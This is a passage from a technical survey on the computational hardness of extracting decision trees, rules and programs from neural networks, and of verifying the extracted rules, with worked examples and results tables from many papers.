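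In this example, Feldman solves the problem by setting the output to 1 whenever the variables of two unconnected vertices are both 0. This adds one term, (NOT xᵤ AND NOT xᵥ), for each such pair and makes the whole function computable from the graph. Koch and colleagues' edge function is also computable from the graph, although their proof is otherwise quite different.

Feldman also proved that, for uniform inputs, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a DNF within a factor of (log(s/ε))^γ of the shortest, for some constant γ > 0, unless NP = RP. The functions in this proof depend on only log₂ n of their n variables, and the permitted error is smaller than one row of the truth table on those variables, so the DNF effectively has to be exact. If the answer can take any form, Servedio reports polynomial-time query algorithms for both trees and DNFs on uniform inputs.

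### Trees from random examples

Lower bounds for learning from random examples alone are much stronger. Pitt and Valiant reported in 1988 that finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, and credited the result to Angluin. Hancock, Jiang, Li and Tromp showed in 1996 that the problem remains hard even if the tree may exceed the minimum size by a factor larger than any constant. Alekhnovich and colleagues raised this to a polynomial factor, and Koch, Strassle and Tan raised it further in another 2023 paper.

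The proofs of the last two results assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so they show nothing if it is false. The other 2023 paper also shows that Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's running time of n^O(log s) is essentially the best possible if small set covers are hard to approximate. Koch notes that the lower bounds in that paper hold even if the algorithm receives a circuit for f, which is close to having a network's weights. In this setting, f only has to match a small tree on inputs from D and can behave differently elsewhere, as a real network might.

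*Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (2024) deals with much less accurate trees. It connects tree learning to the problem of finding the codeword closest to a corrupted message. This connection implies that, if FPT ≠ W[1], no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from random examples a tree even slightly more accurate than a coin flip, even when a small tree fits perfectly. FPT ≠ W[1] means roughly that finding k mutually connected vertices in a graph gets much harder as k grows. This assumption is weaker than the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it could be true even if that hypothesis is false.

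### Shrinking a tree that is already there

Finding a near-smallest tree remains hard even if the original model is a decision tree. Zantema and Bodlaender proved in 2000 that finding the smallest equivalent tree is NP-hard, and Sieling proved in 2008 that finding one within any constant factor of the smallest size is also NP-hard.

The edge function gives a simpler proof. The set of all vertices is always a cover, so a correct but oversized tree for the function is easy to write down. Shrinking that tree nearly to the minimum would give the size of a nearly smallest cover. Koch and colleagues strengthen Sieling's theorem by showing that it holds even when the new tree only has to agree with the old one on most of a given list of inputs.

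This problem is still easier than minimizing general formulas, which is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Two trees differ exactly when some input reaches a leaf labelled 0 in one and a leaf labelled 1 in the other. A program can check every pair of leaves, so it can confirm in polynomial time that a smaller tree is equivalent.

### TREPAN and other practical extractors

Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik introduced TREPAN, a well-known program for extracting trees from networks, in the mid-1990s. It grows a tree greedily and uses the network to label inputs. Ordinary tree learners run short of data deep in the tree, where few training examples satisfy all the tests so far. TREPAN uses a model of the training data to generate more inputs that satisfy those tests, then labels them with the network. Its tests can also take the form "at least m of these n conditions hold", so a single test can compute majority. The user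 sets a limit on the size of the tree.

TREPAN gains speed by giving up any guarantee that its tree is close to the smallest possible, or that it will find an accurate tree of the chosen size whenever one exists. A user can measure how often the tree agrees with the network on fresh inputs. But if the agreement is poor, the user can't tell whether no small tree matches the network well or TREPAN failed to find one.

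Greedy methods can miss very small trees. Suppose the output is the parity of two bits among many, and all inputs are equally likely. Learning either bit alone leaves the output at 50–50, so the two relevant bits score no higher than the irrelevant ones on the standard split measures used by programs such as C4.5 and CART. Yet a four-leaf tree computes the function exactly, and a few queries that flip single bits would identify both variables.

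## Extracting rules from weights and activations

TREPAN only runs the network, but the network's owner can also read its weights and record every unit's output. In the worst case, this extra information does not help find small trees or understand obfuscated code. People don't normally train networks to hide their rules, though, so trained networks may have internal structure that an algorithm can use.

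### Distillation as a formal problem

Distillation means replacing a trained model with a simpler one that behaves almost the same. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) defines the task by analogy with PAC learning. The algorithm receives a model f from a source class F, such as networks of some architecture, and random inputs from an unknown distribution D. As in PAC learning, for every f and D, the algorithm must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model that is ε-close to f and belongs to a target class G, such as decision trees with at most 32 leaves.

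| | PAC learning | PAC-distillation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Given | Random inputs, with f's output on each | Random inputs and f itself, for example as a list of weights |
| Unknown | f and D | D |

Distillation is never harder than learning, because anyone who has f can compute the labels and run a learning algorithm. It can also need much less data. Boix-Adserà calls F perfectly distillable into G if, for every ε and δ above zero, some algorithm succeeds. For any such F and G, ln(1/δ)/ε random inputs are then enough, provided the set of possible inputs is countable. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 that is 300 inputs, while the earlier bound for learning a ten-term DNF over 100 variables was about 110,000.

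To prove this, suppose the inputs are texts. There are finitely many texts up to any given length, and G must contain a model that agrees with f on all of them. Otherwise every model in G would be wrong on at least one, and no algorithm could make the error arbitrarily small when D is uniform over these texts. So the algorithm draws 300 texts, notes the length of the longest, and returns a model that agrees with f on every text up to that length. Its error can exceed 1% only if longer texts make up more than 1% of D, and in that case the chance that all 300 draws miss them is less than 5%.

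If the network has a fixed number of input bits, the same argument needs no data, because G contains a model that computes f exactly. However, the theorem gives no fast way to find that model. The step "returns a model that agrees with f" can require a search as hard as any in the previous sections.

Data matters again when no model in G matches f exactly and the aim is to come close to the best one. Suppose the inputs come in pairs, f always outputs 0, and every model in G outputs 1 on exactly one input from each pair. The best model makes its mistakes on the rarer input of each pair, and only samples from D show which input is rarer. Boix-Adserà proves that the number of samples must grow in proportion to the number of pairs.

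### Finding a tree in the activations

To get a fast algorithm, Boix-Adserà assumes that the network has the linear representation property. Let φ(x) be the vector of outputs of the network's internal units on input x. The property holds for a collection of functions if each function g in it has a weight vector w, with norm at most τ, such that w · φ(x) = g(x) for every x. This means that one extra linear unit attached to the network could output g. Fitting such a unit is called linear probing, and many experiments have used it to recover meaningful features from trained networks.

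For a decision tree, the relevant functions are the ANDs of the conditions along each path that starts at the root. Take a network with 100 input bits that computes "if A, output B; otherwise output C". Its smallest tree has depth two and four leaves. The ANDs are the constant 1 (for the empty path), A, NOT A, A AND B, A AND NOT B, NOT A AND C, and NOT A AND NOT C. The algorithm recovers the tree in four steps:

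1. Probe each of the 200 single conditions, one for each bit and one for its negation. The algorithm fits a linear function of the activations to the condition on uniformly random inputs, and keeps the condition if the fit is good. Suppose only A and NOT A pass.
2. Extend each surviving condition by one more. A can combine with any of the other 99 bits or their negations, and so can NOT A, which gives 396 pairs. An exhaustive search would have to consider 19,800.
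3. Score each AND on random inputs from D. The score is the share of inputs on which the AND is true and the network outputs 1, minus the share on which the AND is true and the network outputs 0. If D is uniform, A AND B scores ¼, A AND NOT B scores −¼, and A combined with any bit other than B scores 0.
4. Assemble the best tree by dynamic programming, which finds the best subtree of each size below each AND. A leaf with output 1 adds its score to the total and a leaf with output 0 subtracts it. Below A, testing B contributes ½ and testing any other bit contributes nothing. Below NOT A, the same is true of C. The total is 1, and since the total always equals twice the agreement rate minus 1, the tree agrees with the network on every input.

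For a deeper tree, the algorithm would also probe the pairs and extend those that pass.

In this example, a standard greedy learner would start with B or C and end up with six leaves, because the output is still 50–50 when only A is known. A probe can find A because it tests whether the activations encode A, not whether A predicts the output.

The limit on the weights keeps the search small. The activations may contain enough information to reconstruct every input bit, so every probe might succeed if the weights were unlimited. With the limit, Boix-Adserà proves that at most 2^(3k+4)τ²b² ANDs of k conditions can pass, where b is the largest possible norm of φ(x).

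The theorem requires the network to compute a decision tree exactly, and the property to hold for every path of that tree. The running time is then polynomial in the number of input bits, the number of units, the tree's size s, 1/ε, log(1/δ), τ, b and, for arbitrary distributions, 2^r, where r is the tree's depth. In a balanced tree, 2^r is about the number of leaves, so this factor adds little to the running time. But a chain of 40 tests has only 41 leaves, while 2^40 is about a trillion. The factor disappears if all inputs are equally likely, because few inputs get far down a long path and the algorithm can cut the tree off at a depth of order log(s/ε). It is an open question whether the factor can be avoided for other distributions.

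This is consistent with the NP-hardness theorems. A correct tree for a graph's edge function has a path that tests an entire vertex cover, so 2^r is exponential in the size of the cover. A network built from a graph also may not have the linear representation property.

### Recovering random trees

To test the algorithm, Boix-Adserà generated five random trees of each depth from two to five, over 100 input bits, and trained a five-layer residual network on examples from each tree. Each training set had 100,000 examples, or a million for depth five. The implementation kept the k best-fitting ANDs at each level instead of applying a fixed threshold.

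| Depth | ANDs kept per level | Agreement for the five trees | Probes | Share of an exhaustive search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 | 100% for all | 2,141 | 11% |
| 3 | 50 | 100% for all | 18,341 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 200 | 100% for all | 93,519 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 10 | 69% to 81% | 7,930 | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 100% for four, 97% for one | 539,362 | 0.02% |

The results suggest that ordinary training can produce the property, at least approximately. But every network was trained on examples generated by a tree with at most 32 leaves, so a small tree that fit the data already existed. Boix-Adserà left tests on less artificial data to future work.

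If the activations encode A only nonlinearly, the probe for A fails and the algorithm never tests the longer ANDs that start with A. It can return a poor tree even though a perfect one with four leaves exists. As with TREPAN, poor agreement does not rule out the existence of a small tree.

Some simple functions have no small decision tree. A tree for majority on 21 bits needs at least 705,432 leaves, because its 1-leaves form a DNF for majority, its 0-leaves form a DNF for the negation, and each DNF needs at least 352,716 terms. Boix-Adserà suggests that the linear representation property could also help extract richer models that are closer to what networks compute, but the paper gives no algorithm for this.

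### Thousands of rules from nine units

Other methods don't assume that the network computes a tree. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) works through a network unit by unit and produces a list of rules that matches it on every input. The networks use ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. As long as the same units stay active, the network's weighted sums are linear functions of the input. The method lists the conditions under which each first-layer unit is active, then combines these lists layer by layer until it has the conditions under which the network outputs "yes".

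Lal and Mithal tested this on networks with only nine hidden units, six in one layer and three in the next, and on tables whose columns each take a few values. They then dropped every rule that applied to none of the training records.

| Dataset | Possible inputs | Rules for "yes" | Rules after pruning | Agreement after pruning | Agreement where the network is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
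| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The last two columns cover test records. On the nursery and car data, the pruned rules match the network on barely half of the records it gets wrong, and an investigator often wants to understand those errors.

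These lists are longer than necessary because the method always considers the columns in the same order, which Lal and Mithal note can split one rule into several longer ones. So the 12,802 rules show how long an exact translation can get in practice, but they are not a lower bound.

### Rules for one layer at a time

Rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions hold" are closer to what a unit computes, since each one is a threshold gate with equal weights. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, looked for such rules in image classifiers. Their method turns a unit's output and each of its inputs into yes-or-no conditions by choosing a cut-off for each. It negates the input conditions whose weights are negative and sorts the input conditions by the size of the weight. Then it tries every M for the first condition, the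 first two, the first three and so on, which gives about n² candidate rules for a unit with n inputs. It picks the rule with the lowest sum of error and a penalty for complexity.

A rule's complexity is the logarithm of its length in disjunctive normal form (DNF), scaled so that the longest possible M-of-N rule for that unit scores 1. For one first-layer unit in a network trained on pictures of clothing, raising the penalty on complexity changed the best rule from 5-of-13 to 3-of-4 and then to a single condition. Written in DNF, these rules contain 6,435, 12 and 1 variable occurrences. The paper gives their errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but these are probably fractions, meaning 2.5%, 4.3% and 13%. It also reports a 0.013% error for rules from a final layer on handwritten digits, while a table of similar rules shows 98.7% accuracy, which is a 1.3% error.

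The main experiments used networks trained on handwritten digits. Each network had two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 linear units and a final layer that scored the ten digits. Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared two activation functions, ReLU and tanh (a smooth step), and trained an autoencoder version, whose first three layers learned to reconstruct the images before the last layer learned the labels.

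| Layer | Network | Complexity | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second | Tanh | 0.18 | 6.6% |
| Second | Tanh | 0.048 | 8.4% |
| Second | Autoencoder | 0.144 | 6.1% |
| Second | Autoencoder | 0.053 | 9.6% |
| Final | Digit classifier | 0.7 | 0.4% |
| Final | Digit classifier | 0.06 | 1.3% |

Accepting a small loss of accuracy makes the rules for the final layer much simpler. With 128 inputs, a complexity of 0.7 means a DNF with roughly 10²⁷ variable occurrences, and 0.06 means one with about 220. The third layer was much harder to describe than the first two in both the ReLU and the tanh network. Its units have many inputs that matter little individually but have a large effect together. An M-of-N rule must either leave such an input out or give it the same weight as the strongest input. In the autoencoder version, the method found no accurate rules of any complexity for the final layer.

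Odense and d'Avila Garcez conclude that rule extraction may be impossible as a general method for explaining hidden layers. Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because they searched only M-of-N rules with the conditions in one fixed order. On small networks, an exhaustive method for finding rule lists was usually slightly more accurate at similar complexity, but it ran out of memory on a network with 25 hidden units. The errors in the table also understate the error of explaining a whole network with rules, because each layer's rules received the network's true activations as input. In a stack of rules, each layer would inherit the errors of the layer below.

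### From networks to programs

A program can be much shorter than a formula because it can contain loops. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method for translating recurrent networks into Python. These networks read a list one item at a time and update a hidden state. MIPS first looks for the smallest network that learns a task perfectly. The hidden states of such a network often fall into a few tight clusters, so the network acts as a finite-state machine.

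For adding two binary numbers, there are four clusters, enough to represent two bits. MIPS tries all 24 ways of matching the clusters to the four pairs of bits and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Its two bits are the current digit of the sum and the carry, as in addition by hand. Michaud and colleagues used a program verifier to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. This kind of search quickly takes much more computation as bits are added, because three bits allow 40,320 matchings and four allow about 20 trillion.

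An extracted program can match the network exactly and still be unreadable. For a network that sums the last five numbers in its input, one version of the extracted code updates five variables with formulas full of constants such as 190 and 480. Changing the coordinates of the hidden state leaves the network's outputs the same, but the extracted code then stores the last five numbers and adds them up.

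MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks that a network had already learned perfectly. It succeeded on the parity of all bits so far but failed on majority, because the network stored information for that task as continuous quantities instead of separate clusters. In other failures, noise put a few wrong entries into the table of state changes, so no simple formula fit it.

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) design a transformer that is easier to translate into code. It keeps every intermediate result as a separate number, and training gradually forces each attention head to copy a single earlier value and each small arithmetic unit to read only two numbers. For the parity of two neighbouring bits x and y, the extracted code simplifies to x + y − 2xy. The extracted programs reached an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, but only 0.67 on binary division by three and 0.02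 on motion in a magnetic field. They also closely reproduced five tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot handle. However, the design makes the architecture less expressive, and tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer. The method also can't explain a transformer already trained in the usual way.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating ordinary transformers into RASP, a programming language whose basic operations imitate attention. The first step is an exact translation, which works if a linear operation can replace the network's normalization layers. This step creates a separate variable for every path that information can take through the network, so the program's length grows exponentially with the number of layers.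 For the task of finding the most frequent character in a text, a one-layer model becomes a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer model becomes one of 16,201,616 lines.

The second step removes every line that has little effect on the output and replaces the remaining matrices with standard operations where possible. Both programs shrink to three lines, which count how often each character occurs and output the most frequent one. This step makes the translation approximate. Huang and colleagues count a translation as successful if the program matches all of the model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

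The method's success depended mostly on whether the model, trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols, still worked on inputs of up to 150. Among models that did, the method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and on nine of 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a grammar). It failed on all the models that did not work on the longer inputs. Some of those models had short programs that matched them at the training lengths, but for others the method found no such program. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model reduces to a simple program of this kind, though parts of one might.

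Attention heads are one candidate for such parts. For each word in a text, a head assigns weights to the words it can draw information from. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, gave a language model examples of these weights and had it write Python programs that predict them from the text alone. They covered all 1,664 heads in four models for about $150. They scored each program by summing the smaller of the true and predicted weights for every pair of words, then dividing by the sum of the larger ones. The best program for each head scored an average of 69% for GPT-2 and 79% for Llama-3B, though an appendix gives 61% for GPT-2. The best program for a head was usually one written for a different head.

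When programs replaced the best-scoring quarter of attention heads, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16%. But some of these heads matter little. In TinyLlama, another of the models, deleting the same heads did no more damage than replacing them until about a quarter were gone. Hayes and colleagues found that many of the high-scoring programs are fairly simple, and in GPT-2 a large share mainly put weight on the first word. The programs also replace only the attention weights. The information a head copies from the words it attends to still depends on the network's own matrices, and the layers between the attention layers are unchanged.

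## Checking rules against the network

Few of the extraction methods above guarantee that their rules match the network. Even NN2Rules, which starts from an exact list of rules, loses that guarantee when it prunes the list. Anyone who wants to rely on such rules has to test them separately. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) studied how hard that test is, and knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules in three decades of work on extraction.

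Wurm's rules have the form "if the input meets condition φ, then the output meets condition ψ". A rule holds for a network if no input is an exception.

### A clause built from ReLU units

To show that checking a single rule is coNP-complete, Wurm turns a 3-SAT formula, an AND of three-condition clauses, into a network of ReLU units. The inputs are real numbers, so the construction must also handle values like 0.5, which are neither true nor false.

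The basic component is a clamp:

clamp(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

This is 0 for x below 0, x itself between 0 and 1, and 1 above that. The network computes two values for each variable x:

- for "x": clamp(2x − 1)
- for "NOT x": clamp(1 − 2x)

At most one of the two is above 0, and at x = 0.5 both are 0. Each clause adds the values of its three conditions and clamps the sum. With A = 0.9, B = 0.5 and C = 0.2, the clause (A OR B OR NOT C) gets 0.8 + 0 + 0.6 = 1.4, which the clamp cuts to 1. For q clauses, the output unit computes

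ReLU(sum of the clause values − (q − 1))

which reaches 1 only if every clause has the value 1. The rule to check is "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1".

If some assignment satisfies the formula, entering it as 0s and 1s makes the output 1, so the rule fails. If some input makes the output 1, then every clause contains a condition with a value above 0. Setting each variable to true if its input is above 0.5, and to false otherwise, makes all of those conditions true, which satisfies the formula. The rule therefore holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so a fast way to check such rules would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

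The factor of 2 in the clamps is essential. If the network used x and 1 − x instead, setting every input to 0.5 would give each clause a sum of 1.5, and the output would be 1 for every formula.

The problem is also in coNP, although an exception could be a real number with infinitely many digits. The short proof lists which ReLU units are active and which of the rule's linear conditions are true, instead of the input itself. Once these are fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can quickly determine whether a matching input exists. An exact checker could try every pattern of active units. The nine-unit networks of Lal and Mithal have at most 512 patterns, but a network with 100 units can have up to 2^100.

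### More expressive rules

Wurm considers four kinds of rules:

- Propositional rules combine conditions on single quantities, such as "income is between 20,000 and 30,000".
- Oblique rules can also use weighted sums, such as "income minus twice the debt is at least 10,000".
- M-of-N rules count how many conditions on a list hold.
- Monotonicity rules compare two inputs, as in "if income rises and debt does not, the score does not fall".

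Checking is coNP-complete for all four kinds of rule, so by this measure the more expressive rules are no harder to check than the simplest. Running two copies of the network side by side, one on each input, turns a monotonicity rule into an oblique rule.

The same holds for networks of threshold gates with Boolean inputs, but in one of Wurm's proofs for these networks, all the difficulty comes from the rule. The proof uses the rule "if F is true, then something impossible happens", which holds for any network exactly when the formula F is unsatisfiable. This proof does not apply to short rules. The ReLU proof is more informative because its rule only limits each input to an interval, and the difficulty comes from the network.

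### Contradictions and gaps

Some faults in a set of rules do not depend on which network the rules describe. Wurm calls a set consistent if at least one network satisfies all its rules, and exhaustive if the rules allow at most one output for each input. The rules "if x ≤ 0, output 0" and "if x is between −1 and 1, output 1" are neither consistent nor exhaustive, because they contradict each other at x = 0 and leave the output at x = 2 open.

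Rules that all hold for a network are consistent, because that network satisfies them. If they are also exhaustive, they determine its output on every input. But both properties are coNP-hard to check for propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules. For example, "always output 0" and "if F is true, output 1" are consistent exactly when the formula F is unsatisfiable. Both properties are trivial to check for monotonicity rules, which are always consistent and never exhaustive because every constant function satisfies them.

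Wurm also proves that a finite set of propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules can fully determine a ReLU network's function only if that function is constant. If the function is not constant, there is a small region of inputs where its output varies linearly and no rule's condition switches between true and false. A slightly different network can give some inputs in this region the outputs that the original network gave to neighbouring inputs. The new network still satisfies every rule, because the original already produced each of those outputs under the same conditions.

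This limit depends on exact real numbers. On a computer, a network has finitely many inputs, so a long enough list can determine every output. Even for real-valued outputs, rules can confine a score to a narrow range, which is often all a user needs.

### Ten thousand random tests

Random testing avoids the search for an exception but gives a weaker guarantee. If a rule agrees with the network in 10,000 independent tests, its error rate is at most about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. This bound comes from the same calculation as for PAC learning and doesn't depend on the size of the network or the form of the rule. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million tests.

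The bound holds only if the investigator chooses the rule before drawing the test inputs. If the investigator tests 1,000 candidate rules on the same 10,000 inputs and keeps one that passes, the bound rises to about 0.1%.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a general lower bound on the number of trials such tests need. A procedure that is sure to confirm a true claim eventually, and confirms a false one with probability at most α, needs at least ln(1/α)/D\* trials on average. D\* measures how much information each trial gives for distinguishing the actual system from the most similar system for which the claim is false. For a perfect rule and the claim "the error rate is below 0.03%", D\* is about 0.0003, so the minimum at α = 5% is again about 10,000 trials. For the claim "the rule is never wrong", the most similar failure is a rule that is wrong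 on a single input, and D\* is about the probability of drawing that input.

An exception that affects one input in 100,000 has a 90% chance of being missed by all 10,000 tests. If the network makes a million decisions a day, the exception will come up about ten times daily. The bound also applies only to the distribution that produced the tests. Suppose a loan network approves every application that contains one particular 12-digit reference number. A rule that omits this number will pass almost any random test, but an applicant who knows the number can get a loan every time.

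Sampling can also be unreliable for explaining single decisions. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) used formal verification to check explanations from two popular sampling methods and found that at most a quarter of them guaranteed the network's output.

Even perfect agreement on outputs would not show that the rules describe how the network computes. He and colleagues construct two systems, a recurrent network of four noisy parity units and a simple chain of units, that give the same outputs with the same probabilities after two steps. Tests that compare only these outputs cannot tell the two apart, however many are run. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four takes about four trials.

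### Eleven blocks or fifteen

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) compares a check on test data with a check on all possible inputs. The model it studies classifies handwritten digits from images divided into sixteen blocks, each with one of four brightness levels. Simas asked how many blocks are enough to determine the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is right. A rule that uses only some of the blocks can match the model exactly only if those blocks determine the prediction.

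Eleven blocks are enough to determine the prediction on 510 distinct held-out inputs, because any two of these inputs that match on those blocks get the same prediction. Fifteen blocks are necessary over all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) combinations of brightness levels. For each of the four additional blocks, Simas gives two inputs that differ only in that block and get different predictions.

The held-out inputs can show that a block is needed only if two of those inputs agree on all the retained blocks. If two blocks are always dark or bright together in the data, either can replace the other, and five different sets of eleven blocks pass the test. The eleven blocks were also fitted to these 510 inputs, so the error bound for fresh random tests does not apply to them.

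Simas could check all 4.3 billion combinations because the model is a decision tree with 121 leaves. Each leaf corresponds to a box, which gives the brightness levels allowed for each block. A block is necessary exactly when two leaves with different predictions have boxes that overlap on the other fifteen blocks. The tree has 7,260 pairs of leaves, so checking all sixteen blocks takes at most about 116,000 comparisons. Testing the blocks one at a time is enough here because every combination counts as a possible input. When some combinations are missing, two blocks may each be removable alone but not together.

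A neural network does not come with a short list of boxes. If the model is an arbitrary circuit, checking whether even one input can be removed is coNP-complete. The full check may also be too strict, because some of the 4.3 billion combinations don't look like handwriting. The number of blocks needed for all realistic images is between eleven and fifteen.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

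In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for a method between random testing and checking every input. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They aimed to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible sequences.

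Each proof consists of a theorem that a certain program never overestimates the model's accuracy, whatever its weights, and a record of running that program on the actual weights. The record makes up almost all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

The models' attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. Gross and colleagues used this to reduce the number of cases. Because attention takes a weighted average, they only had to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the model is right on all such simplified versions of a sequence, it is right on the sequence itself. Even shorter proofs group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst one.

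| Method | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared numbers | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Use the cheapest bound on the attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% |

The correction in the table deals with a common source of loose bounds. When two parts of a calculation depend on the same number, taking the worst case of each part separately may assume that the number is 5 in one part and 60 in the other. The correction moves the average effect of the shared number into one part, leaving only small deviations in the other. This doubles the proved accuracy with a proof of about the same length.

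The proofs remain valid even if the explanation behind them is wrong, because they assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. A poor explanation only makes the bound looser. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same length, bounds were tighter for models that followed the simplified description of attention more closely.

Short proofs avoid more computation as the input gets longer. For sequences of twenty numbers, running every sequence would take about 2^148 operations, while the three-number method proves an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. For the four-number models, 10,000 random tests would usually support a higher accuracy than any of the short proofs, above 99.8% at 95% confidence. However, a short proof has no risk of error from an unlucky sample, and its length and tightness also measure how much of the model the explanation covers.

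### Small errors that add up

The shortest proofs lose so much accuracy mainly because their worst-case errors compound. In these transformers, the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. The product's largest component is about 620 times as large as the next, and reflects little more than the size of the number attended to. Replacing the product with this component causes only a small error.

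But computing the full product takes time. A shorter proof could simplify each matrix before multiplying, which leaves a small error in each. Unless we know how these errors interact, the proof must cover the worst case, in which they reinforce one another as much as possible. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the accuracy bound useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up in practice. They also found no faster way to check how the attention head copies numbers than multiplying out the matrices.

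Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the method to a layer of ReLU units in networks that add two numbers and take the remainder on division by 59. They found that the layer approximates an integral, with each unit contributing a rectangle under a curve. In one network, this explanation led to a quick proof of upper bounds on the approximation's relative error, ranging from 0.48 to 0.70 depending on the curve's frequency. Running the network on every input shows that the actual errors are only 0.03 to 0.05.

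Failed proofs can also expose wrong explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) describes 100 networks trained to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Proofs based on an earlier explanation of such networks gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0% for all 100. Proofs based on a new explanation gave a bound of nearly 100% for about half of them and 0% for the rest. Inspection showed that many of the networks with a 0% bound did not fit the new explanation. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input.

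In all these studies, people had to work out a separate proof for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, an auxiliary model that represents the activations of many layers as combinations of learned features. The proof bounds the difference between the real activations and the crosscoder's approximation of them, layer by layer. Each layer can multiply the previous error by some factor and adds a new one. If the factor is 2, an error in the first layer can grow 1,024-fold over the next ten. For a small language model that writes children's stories, the method gives useful bounds for single layers of the kind Yip and colleagues studied, but no useful bound for the whole model.

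Compact proofs also need a good explanation of the model to start from, which is hard to find even for very small models. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks, and ARC wrote that researchers were not close to fully understanding them.

Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks with random weights. The method starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates averages, correlations and higher-order statistics of the activations one layer at a time, without running any inputs through the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it estimated the average output more accurately than random sampling using the same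 amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of over 100. Its advantage was greater for rarer events, which sampling is most likely to miss. However, these networks were untrained, and the accuracy guarantee is an average over random weights, so it does not bound the error for any particular network.

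## Explaining one decision or isolating one circuit

The barriers so far concern rules that describe all or most of a network's behaviour. A rejected loan applicant may only want to know which facts decided their case, and a researcher may only want to find the part of a network that produces one behaviour. Each answer is a short list of input features or units, but finding a shortest list is often just as hard.

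### What was enough, and what would have changed it

Take a network with five input bits, A to E, and two hidden ReLU units:

- h₁ = ReLU(A + B − 1)
- h₂ = ReLU(C + D + E − 2)

The network outputs 1 if h₁ + h₂ is at least 1, so it computes (A AND B) OR (C AND D AND E). If all five bits are 1, both units output 1, and so does the network.

Here A and B are a sufficient reason, because they keep h₁ at 1, which fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. C, D and E together are another. A contrastive reason is a set of features whose values can be changed to get a different output. A and C are one, since setting both to 0 turns off both units. Changing A alone is not enough, because h₂ stays at 1.

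Every contrastive reason shares a feature with every sufficient reason. If they shared none, changing the contrastive features could change the output while the sufficient features stayed fixed, which contradicts the fact that fixing the sufficient features fixes the output.

Both sufficient reasons in the example are subset-minimal, meaning that neither would still be sufficient if a feature were removed, but one is shorter. An algorithm can find a subset-minimal reason with one check per feature by starting with all five features and trying to drop each in turn. The result depends on the order. Trying A, B, C, D, E leaves C, D and E, while the reverse order leaves the shorter reason, A and B. Finding the shortest reason therefore requires a search.

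### Single units, trees and networks

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) classified four questions about a single input by computational complexity for three kinds of model.

| Question | Single threshold gate | Decision tree | ReLU network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can changing at most k features flip the output? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
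| Is this set a sufficient reason? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many settings of the other features give output 1? | #P-complete | fast | #P-complete |

A #P-complete problem is as hard as counting the inputs that make a formula true, which researchers believe is harder than anything in Σ₂ᵖ.

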